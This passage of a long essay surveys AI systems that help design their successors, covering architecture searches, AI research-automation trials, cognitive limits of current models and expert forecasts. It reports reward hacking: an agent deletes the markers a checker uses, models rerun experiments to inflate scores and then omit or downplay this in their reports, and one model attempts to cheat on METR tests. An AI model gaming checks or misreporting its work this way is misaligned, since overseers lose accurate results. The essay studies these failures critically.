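In some of the other finalists, a path for nearby words and a path for distant ones shared a fixed total weight, so giving more to one left less for the other. The best design let both stay open at once and let different parts of the network learn how long to retain information. It therefore made better use of a limited memory, which was the search's only goal.

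ASI-Arch discarded any design whose training error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a large gain probably meant that the network had access to the words it was supposed to predict. The rule is sensible, but it would also have discarded any design that really was that much better.

### A memory designed by sixteen copies

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of problem to a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Sixteen copies worked as a team, each with private notes and a profile of a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering. They tried to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design. They could change how its fixed store was organised, updated and read, as long as each training step took less than 1.2 times as long as before.

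In each round, one copy proposed a change and two AI reviewers checked it. If it passed, a separate agent wrote the code. A formula determined which copy went next, favouring those that had recently produced improvements but occasionally giving the others a turn. In 80 rounds, the team tested 63 designs.

The store in these networks is a matrix, or grid of numbers. Given a key *k*, which works like a label, the matrix *M* produces a prediction *Mk* of the information that goes with it. The network compares this prediction with the actual information and uses the error to correct *M*. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a single list of numbers, *c*, that applies to every label, so the prediction becomes roughly

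*c* + *Mk*.

It corrects *c* first and then uses *M* for the remaining error. Similarly, a shopkeeper might remember that most things in the shop cost about $10 and memorise only how much each item's price differs from $10.

Several copies contributed to the design. One added *c*, building on a human paper. Another changed how the network interpreted its labels, and one with a background in adaptive filtering changed the size of the corrections. A later version corrected the matrix before applying *c*, which made the network better at predicting text but worse at retrieving facts. A copy with a different background noticed this and reversed the order.

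The search used a quick test of whether a network could find a fact planted in a long text, and the score on this test rose from 29% to 50%. On a fuller version, the score rose only from 26% to 30%, and in networks with 1.3 billion parameters it rose only from 66.9% to 67.3%. The quick test marks answers differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the winner among 63 designs on a noisy test will usually look better than it is. The larger network did improve in every category, including common-sense questions, where its score rose from 52.7% to 54.5%.

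The trial also bears on the earlier worry that many copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots. Without the disciplinary profiles, the team found its best design in round 22 and never improved on it. By the search's own score, the gain was about half as large as with the profiles. Removing the copies' private notes worsened the results similarly. Different instructions and experiences therefore seem to make copies more useful to one another, though each version was run only once.

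### Programs that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to search for better computer programs. Its results include faster ways of multiplying matrices and improvements to chip circuits, as Genewein and colleagues mention. One of its algorithms multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. It also sped up a program used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, and so reduced Gemini's training time by about 1%. This is a small case of recursive improvement, in which the system made the next model faster to train without changing what kind of mind it was.

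The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, comes closer to a designer working on itself. It starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with a few tools, and has the agent change its own code. The system tests each new version on a set of programming problems and keeps versions in a branching archive, so it can return to an older one and try a different change.

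Over 80 rounds, which cost about $22,000, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, rose from 20% to 50% of problems solved. A similar search raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14% to 31%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, a way to compare several attempts at a problem, and better management of their context window. The last change eased a memory limit by using the same space more efficiently. The underlying language model never changed, so the successor was the same mind with better tools and working methods.

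OpenAI has described one model training another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a short prompt to identify training settings, choose GPUs and run Luna's post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. An OpenAI employee later qualified the claim. If the account is broadly right, this is one of the closest public examples of an AI building a successor. Luna was smaller than Sol because OpenAI wanted a smaller model.

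### Where the direction came from

The table gives a judgement of which limit each search eased, who chose that direction, and how new the result was.

| Search | Limit eased | Who chose the direction | New or recombined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | None in particular | People, through the score and the list of parts | Recombined |
| ASI-Arch | Poor use of a fixed memory | People chose the problem, AI the mechanism | Mostly recombined |
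| Context-First DeltaNet | Poor use of a fixed memory | People chose the problem, AI the mechanism | New arrangement of known parts |
| AlphaEvolve | Cost and speed of computing | People chose the problem, AI the method | Some new results |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Poor tools and poor use of the context window | People chose the tests, AI what to change | Mostly familiar engineering |

Liu and colleagues tested how much the score affects the designs. Their main search rewarded predicting text, answering common-sense questions and retrieving facts equally. They ran a second search with the same kind of team and the same budget, but rewarded only text prediction. Its best design was much better on one of two prediction tests, but worse on the other and at both common sense and retrieval. Equally capable designers therefore produced a design with a better memory when the score rewarded retrieval.

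An AI can also propose bold designs because its instructions call for them. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) describes an architecture search with a fixed task and measure of success, in which the prompt states that the earlier designs are not the best possible and instructs the AI to look for improvements. The prompt in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) requires every design to contain at least one new structural principle, but also to follow the given research direction exactly.

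In *ArchAgent* (2026), AlphaEvolve worked on a cache, a small, fast memory inside a computer processor. AlphaEvolve could have rewritten any part of the simulated processor, but the researchers restricted it to the rule that decides what to discard when the cache is full. It therefore could not have enlarged the cache, even if the cache was too small. The researchers scored each rule mainly by how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle.

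ASI-Arch gave AI judgement a little more influence. One-third of a design's score came from a language model that rated the design's efficiency, elegance, complexity and novelty. The rest of the score flattened out as designs improved, while the model's ratings kept rising, so the ratings mattered more later in the search. But people had chosen those qualities and set the rating scale by giving DeltaNet 5 points and a newer human design 10.

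Raising a score can also be easier than improving the ability it is supposed to measure. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to get the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent to stop inventing the output of tools it had not used. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect the problem. An AI that designed other AIs this way might hide the evidence of a limit and report that the limit was gone.

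None of these searches shows which limits an AI would want to remove if it were free to choose. To find out, researchers would have to let the AI decide how designs are scored, or offer it several equally successful designs with different limits and see which it kept. Its choice might still reflect what it had read about good design, so they would need to repeat the test with models trained on different material.

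### New ideas and old ones

Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs to their sources. It attributed about 52% to human papers and 38% to lessons from the system's own experiments, and counted the remaining 10% as original. Among the 105 best designs, the original share fell to 6.6% and the share from experiments rose to 45%. These designs relied heavily on standard components and rarely used exotic ones, such as mechanisms inspired by physics. The percentages are rough, because they depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as original.

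*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends this work from designing networks to preparing training data and designing training algorithms. For network design, it too gave the AI about 150 entries from 100 papers before the search began. These entries made good proposals more likely, but probably also encouraged the AI to stay close to what people had already tried.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that agents struggled to come up with new ways to train a model. It suspected that the agents were relying too heavily on changes other people had published, so it repeated the test without internet access. The newer models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked all resembled ones in the research literature.

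People and AI systems have both contributed to records in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon, a training method from original human research, cut the time by 21% in October 2024. AI systems have helped with four recent improvements to the record. On a different problem, an AI method wrote a program for graphics chips that ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the problem thought its strategy was similar to the best human ones "but executed better".

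Good execution may be enough for a designer to make progress. Genewein and colleagues note that AI algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes, with relatively few breakthroughs like the transformer. ASI-Arch's lessons also helped outside the family of networks where it learned them. When the system applied them to GLA, another human design, the average score rose by two points, although two other designs gained much less.

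Recombining known ideas could therefore produce a mind somewhat better than its predecessor. It is less clear that recombination would remove a limit that nobody yet knows how to remove, such as the interference that comes from reusing codes. So far, AI systems have found better ways to work with a small store, but nobody has asked them to look for a mind that generalises well without interference.

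### Inventing a method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself using its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a method of their own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

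On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting point. But the method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from luck. Adjusting for both lowers the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made essentially no progress, reaching 2% according to Owen's full report of the same title (2026).

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best, which lets chance improve the score of a useless method. Their working notes show that they knew this, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. An AI that judges its own designs this way could easily choose a successor that scored well by luck over a better one.

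Newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training, so their results could not show whether they could have invented it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several poor results. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only difficulty, since even models that had probably seen it in training had trouble making it work.

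### Research without a score

Many questions in AI research have no score to improve, so someone has to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this kind of research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. The human authors then graded its paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

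The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

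The two agents gave up on good ideas too early. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, usually after experiments too small to show whether those aims were achievable. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Each left more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human authors did, and the agents' own review tool never accepted a draft. The agents needed to start again, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

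The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. When the researchers repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, nearly all the same failures appeared. The results suggest that an AI told only to "build a better mind" might fall back on a modest improvement it could defend, even if it could have built something better. Omohundro predicts that an agent will look for ways to improve itself, but it would also need to persist with an idea after the first bad experiment.

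Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their study, while Epoch AI found inflated results in its own. The studies used different models and tasks, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. An agent may learn to focus on raising the number when given a numerical target, and to claim less when facing a critical reviewer, but neither habit would help it recognise a much better mind when designing AI systems.

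### How quickly AI researchers are improving

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures an AI system's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. If it keeps doubling at the reported rate, it will grow tenfold in another year, to nearly seven working weeks.

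The measurement is becoming harder to interpret. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR's June 2026 test of Sol gave a result of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged, partly from other tests, that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

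Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Tests need answers that a program can mark, so they favour neat tasks over messy ones. Naam cites OpenAI's figures for work inside the company, where the length of task that AI could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. The slower growth fits the pattern in the other trials, where AI did well when it had a clear score and badly when it had to decide what was worth doing. Naam's evidence does not show that progress on messier work has stopped, and METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

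AI can speed up the design of its successors without running a whole project. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain this figure is. The underlying index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement.

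In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight, since making an employee faster does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. AI helped mostly as an assistant to human researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the review found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, broadly agreed with the review. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, partly to avoid showing competitors how to go faster, so outsiders cannot check which parts of its models AI helped to design.

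## Which human limits today's AI systems already lack

Human engineers have been designing non-human minds for years. Those minds show which human limits designers leave out when they have little reason to keep them.

The easiest limit to compare is how much information is available at once. A person who hears a list of unrelated words can repeat about five. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public model in late 2026, has a context window of one million tokens, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. A token is a word or part of a word, and a million tokens are about 750,000 English words. By the estimates in *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), *War and Peace* and *Great Expectations* together would just about fill a window of that size.

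Models also read and write much faster than people. An adult who reads 240 words a minute needs nearly 40 hours for *War and Peace*. Fable 5.2 can take it in as a single input for about $6, at the price of $8 per million tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts Claude Opus 5's writing speed at 52.8 tokens a second, which is about 2,400 words a minute. At that speed, its longest possible answer, about 96,000 words, would take 40 minutes. A typist working at 40 words a minute would need 40 hours to copy it out. The advantage is smaller in writing than in reading because a model can process the words of its input in parallel but has to write one token at a time, since each depends on the ones before.

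No person knows as much about as many subjects as today's AI systems do. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The model could use tools during the test, so the score does not measure stored knowledge alone. But Genewein and colleagues say that current systems can already memorise large parts of the internet, and they expect the technical limit to be much higher.

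Copying and tirelessness matter most in combination. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (separate running systems that each did part of the job), which worked around the clock for eight days. If a thousand of them ran the whole time, they put in 192,000 hours, about a century of full-time work for one person. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface, network drivers and an installer. In another demonstration, 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, which had taken an earlier research version of Claude 11 days. Anthropic chose these examples, so they are better evidence of what such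 teams can do than of how they usually perform.

What one copy learns while doing a job stays in its context window unless the copy writes it down for the others. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical systems could also each work out how their own experience should change their parameters, and then all adopt the average change. Developers already do something similar during training, when many processors compute updates from different data at the same time, but copies in everyday use do not normally learn from one another this way.

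A model also has no natural lifespan. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 unavailable and later restored access to it. A model in storage doesn't age, although the world it learned about keeps changing.

### Finding a fact and following a story

A model can have a whole book in its context window and still use it badly. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It compared recall (finding a fact stated in the text) with two other abilities, state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means working out how things stand after a long series of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after thousands of swaps. Pattern learning means using many examples to predict a new case, such as a chess player's next move, given their earlier games.

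With inputs of 512,000 tokens, the leading commercial models in the test, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had nearly perfect recall. But they often did no better than simple guessing strategies when following cups, counting coins moving between piles, or tracking orders in a market. Across the wider set of models, scores on the tracking and pattern tasks fell by as much as 80% as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The decline in pattern learning is especially odd because more examples should make prediction easier.

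The cup game needs very little memory, because a player has to remember only where the balls are now. A person with enough time could get every answer right. Many of the models instead wrote out the swaps one by one until they reached the limit on answer length. A short program would have tracked the cups perfectly, but the researchers had told the models not to write one. A model that can use code can therefore avoid this weakness in a formal game, but probably not when following the changing loyalties in a long novel.

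Newer models have the same trouble to a lesser degree. GraphWalks tests how well a model follows links through a large network written out as text. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens of input and 79.4 with a million, according to Agentpedia. The older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But not every test shows a clear decline. *GraphNIAH* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60% as its input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed around 40%. Neither change was statistically significant.

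How well a model uses information can depend on where it appears in the text, as well as on the text's length. In *General Decision Models* (2026), three models made the least use of evidence near the middle of their input. People who hear a long list also tend to forget the middle, but a model still has access to the middle of its input.

### Working with a short memory

Long context windows are expensive. Belcak and colleagues found that each output token from three large open models cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token window.

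Adapting a model to a longer context window can also make it worse at other things. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares short- and long-window versions of the same models. The long-window versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. The models were fairly small, so the penalty may be different for the largest ones.

Developers have several ways to avoid filling the window. With retrieval, a program searches a large store of documents and gives the model only the passages that seem relevant. An agent can also record what it has found or decided in a memory file and look it up later. When the window is nearly full, the model can write a short summary of the work so far, and a new session begins with only that summary and the original task.

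Belcak and colleagues tested how much an agent loses by summarising its history. Some agents kept the full history of a job, some summarised it whenever it reached a set length, and some summarised after every action and discarded the rest. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model and test | Full history | Summary at a set length | Summary after every action |
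|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

The middle column slightly overstates how well summarising works, because it shows the best of several settings. The last column is more surprising, because those agents typically never had more than 7,000 to 9,000 tokens in view, about as much as a long magazine article, yet they lost at most 3.3 percentage points. A huge context window therefore adds little to success on these particular jobs.

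The same approach worked for long documents. The researchers put each document in a file and let the model select which parts to open. Compared with reading everything at once, this changed Opus 4.5's scores by −0.4 to +40 points, depending on the test, and improved GPT-5.6 Sol's on every test.

Summaries lose information. Belcak and colleagues imagine an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and later has to report the result of one of them. No short summary can contain every toss, so the agent will eventually fail. They propose saving the full record in a file that the agent can search. This works well for questions about a single toss, but it helps less when the answer depends on comparing many entries.

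Training can make a model better at this kind of bookkeeping. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a fairly small open model that learned to manage its own context. On a test that required combining information from a whole document, it did worse than GPT-5.4 on short documents but matched it on those longer than 40,000 tokens, where GPT-5.4's results began to decline. But when asked to find the most common words in a text, the small model used a method that discarded too much, and its answers got worse as the texts grew.

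According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, more than its context window can hold, and uses its own notes to improve its work. People also rely on notes, but a person who loses a notebook still remembers something of the project. An agent that starts a new session has only what it wrote down. If it left out a detail that seemed unimportant at the time, nothing will remind it that the detail existed.

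### Weights that stop changing

Agents need notes partly because a model's weights, or parameters, usually stay fixed once training ends, so experience does not normally change the model. Claude Opus 5's training data stops in May 2026, so it can learn of later events only from text that someone puts in its context window or that it looks up. A person who works somewhere for a year gets better at the job without rereading their notes every morning.

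Developers could keep training a model after its release, but new training changes the same weights that store what it has already learned. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning research, therefore groups methods partly by whether new and old knowledge collide, stay separate or merge.

No method of keeping a model up to date yet does everything well. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several, from rewriting the model's instructions to changing its weights. Methods that use distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of another model or of a better-informed version of itself, added knowledge steadily but had difficulty replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing them, but it easily went wrong when the reward contained errors. The best choice depended on how the world had changed, and sometimes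 outside aids such as notes were enough.

Developers also have a practical reason to leave weights alone. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is the loss of its certification, rather than the computing time. Before customers rely on a model, people measure its abilities, look for dangerous behaviour and test it with other software. Those results apply only to the exact weights tested, so they would go out of date every day if the model learned something new every day. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without altering the developer's released file. This might satisfy an auditor who checks the file, but if the model has learned anything, its behaviour must have changed too.

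Continual learning has made progress in 2026, but mostly in research. The models people use still depend largely on notes, retrieval and being replaced by newer models.

### Mistakes learned from people

Language models learn from text whose writers had small working memories and the usual human biases. The memory limit may shape the text, because people write for readers who can follow only a few things at a time. Writers use short sentences, repeat names and keep related facts close together. A model trained on such text gets little practice at combining twenty scattered facts. But this can't be the only reason models have trouble with many items at once, since Sathe and colleagues found a similar limit in a network that learned an artificial task.

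Researchers know more about the biases. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), another survey, traces them to three causes. Models learn from human writing, which contains human errors. The design of a transformer can also make the order of information matter when it shouldn't, because the model processes each word using only the words before it. And when developers train a model on people's ratings, it may learn to give the answers that biased raters prefer.

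Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text, from those of finetuning, when it learns from examples of how to follow instructions. They trained two small pretrained models on each other's finetuning examples and then measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same finetuning. The two original models differed in design as well as in training text, so the experiment does not prove that the text alone was responsible, but a check on two other models with more similar designs gave a similar result.

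If human text were the only influence, better models might just become better imitations of people. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that this was half true of models from 2023 and 2024. They used 16 classic psychology questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. In one preference question, someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the $500. In a second version, the person receives $2,000 and must either lose $500 for certain or take an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people then gamble, although the final amounts are the same in both versions.

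On the questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On the questions about beliefs, the more advanced models answered less like humans. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues suspect that human ratings made the models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate.

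More recent models also do better than people on at least one famous error. Suppose Tomasz spends every weekend photographing birds. Many people would think it likelier that he drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club than that he drives a truck. That can't be right, because every truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club is also a truck driver. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives this example and reviews earlier results. GPT-3 made this kind of mistake, while GPT-5 made it in 18.8% of its judgements in a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues, compared with 58.5% for people.

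Other biases have changed in a stranger way. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six human biases. Each of 30 business decisions came in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail. In a test for anchoring, for example, a manager might be asked whether they want to allocate more than 74% of a budget to something, and then how much they want to allocate. People's answers drift towards 74%.

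The models' answers also showed strong anchoring, but this was the only one of the six biases that ran in the human direction. On four of the others, including loss aversion and the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or a loss, all seven models leaned the opposite way from people. With only five questions for each bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for the gain-or-loss descriptions. The models may overcorrect because their training data contains so much about these famous biases. Shifting an answer in the opposite direction because of an irrelevant detail is no more rational than shifting it in the human direction, so a successor could lose a human bias and gain a new one.

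Results on patience also conflict. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that models were more patient than people, but the review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models discounted later rewards more steeply than people do. But those models chose more consistently than people in gambling-like tasks.

### Practice with right answers

Developers increasingly train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write or rate the reasoning, so the model can move away from human habits that produce wrong answers.

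Training could plausibly remove base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will flag 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are not. Someone who tests positive therefore has only a 9 in 108 chance of being ill, or about 8%, though many people would guess about 90%. A developer can generate thousands of problems like this one and mark the answers automatically. A choice between $500 and a gamble has no correct answer, so this training would affect such choices only indirectly.

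So far, the benefit does not seem to carry over well to matters of judgement. Reasoning models usually get a lot of training on checkable problems, yet Kraishan found them no less biased than similar models that answered at once. Longer reasoning did not help either, although some models never reasoned for long. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens, however many the researcher allowed. Telling the models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested for it, but five are too few to be sure of the effect.

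Jhang tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. People can sometimes improve an estimate by averaging several guesses, so Jhang asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one. The only effect clearly large enough to matter across 45 planned tests was an increase in error in an older open model. Jhang also concludes that a model can do probability arithmetic almost perfectly while irrelevant context still sways its answers. Training on checkable outcomes can evidently teach a model to solve the disease problem, but the model also has to recognise when an ordinary decision has the same structure.

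### What the engineers were paid to improve

Software doesn't get tired or have a natural lifespan, so engineers never had to decide to leave those limits out. Long context windows are better evidence of what designers choose, because they took deliberate work to build and add to the cost of each use. Even so, developers do not always provide the longest window they can, and cost is a likely reason. Agentpedia gives Claude Fable 5's default window as one million tokens, but Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists only 500,000 for the same model in its chat service.

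Tests also influence which limits designers remove. Yen and colleagues observe that developers still judge long-context models overwhelmingly by recall, which is also what the models do best. State tracking gets less attention and remains poor. Hardly anyone chooses a model for its resistance to anchoring. Designers have kept weights fixed because changing them is risky and would make existing test results less useful. The record is consistent with designers dropping a limit when doing so is easy and improves test scores, but also with the remaining limits just being harder to remove.

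An AI designer might follow the same rule and still make different choices, because it would face different tradeoffs. If it could repeat every safety test within an hour of each change, it would have less reason to keep a successor's weights fixed. It might still fix them if it wanted the successor to keep a particular goal, even if changing them would improve the successor's score. People also design models for customers, who want to load long documents and get quick replies, and an AI designer might not have such customers.

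An advanced AI designing new minds would probably start from an existing AI system rather than a human mind. That system would already be free of the human seven-digit limit on memory span, so the remaining limits would be those of current AI. Some of these could be hard for the designer to see. For example, if its judgements drifted towards whatever number it had just read, its scores for its successors could easily drift the same way.

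## What researchers and forecasters expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will overtake people and what will happen afterwards. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from October 2023. The researchers contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

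The surveys are about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much higher bar than human-level AI, which only has to match the median person on most tasks. Every task includes designing AI, so any researcher who gives a date for high-level machine intelligence has accepted that machines can become better at designing AI than the people who do it today.

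### After the machines catch up

Respondents then say what they would expect next. They estimate how likely it is that machines will soon be "vastly better than humans at all professions", and how likely it is that the rate of technological improvement will increase dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. They also read a summary of the argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI does "nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. They then answer the question, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" The table gives the median answers.

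| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

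The medians hardly moved in seven years, although AI changed enormously. Perhaps researchers have a settled view, or perhaps the questions are so abstract that nothing they see at work is relevant to them. Respondents also disagreed more than the medians suggest. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 46% thought the explosion argument was more likely wrong than right, 33% thought the opposite, and only 21% chose the middle answer, which was the median.

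The 10% chance within two years may understate the odds that an AI designer would improve on us, because the question requires a vast improvement in every profession. A successor only somewhat more capable than people would not count. The question is also too generous in one way, since "vastly better" can mean "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that did every job about as well as a good human worker, at a thousandth of the cost, would qualify without being a more capable mind. The question also leaves open who designs the machine, so we could not infer from a confident yes what an AI would choose to build.

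AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited responded, about 10%. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2047 in the survey a year earlier and 2061 in the first survey. The answers are now two years old, and the organisers suspect that the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

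In a smaller, more recent poll, from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about recursive improvement, which it described as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen. The sample is too small for these percentages to be very precise, but the poll's question is closer than AI Impacts' to whether a mind will build a better mind.

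### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives much earlier dates. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The first system would be a very strong designer of AI systems, and the second would be more capable than a human mind by almost any definition.

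Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's review of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Their most aggressive earlier forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They concluded that their model had been wrong and looked for the reasons. But the measurement could also be too high. METR would not have been surprised if progress from all causes had sped up by a factor of only 1.3 instead of 1.9, which would reduce AI's contribution to a factor of about 1.24.

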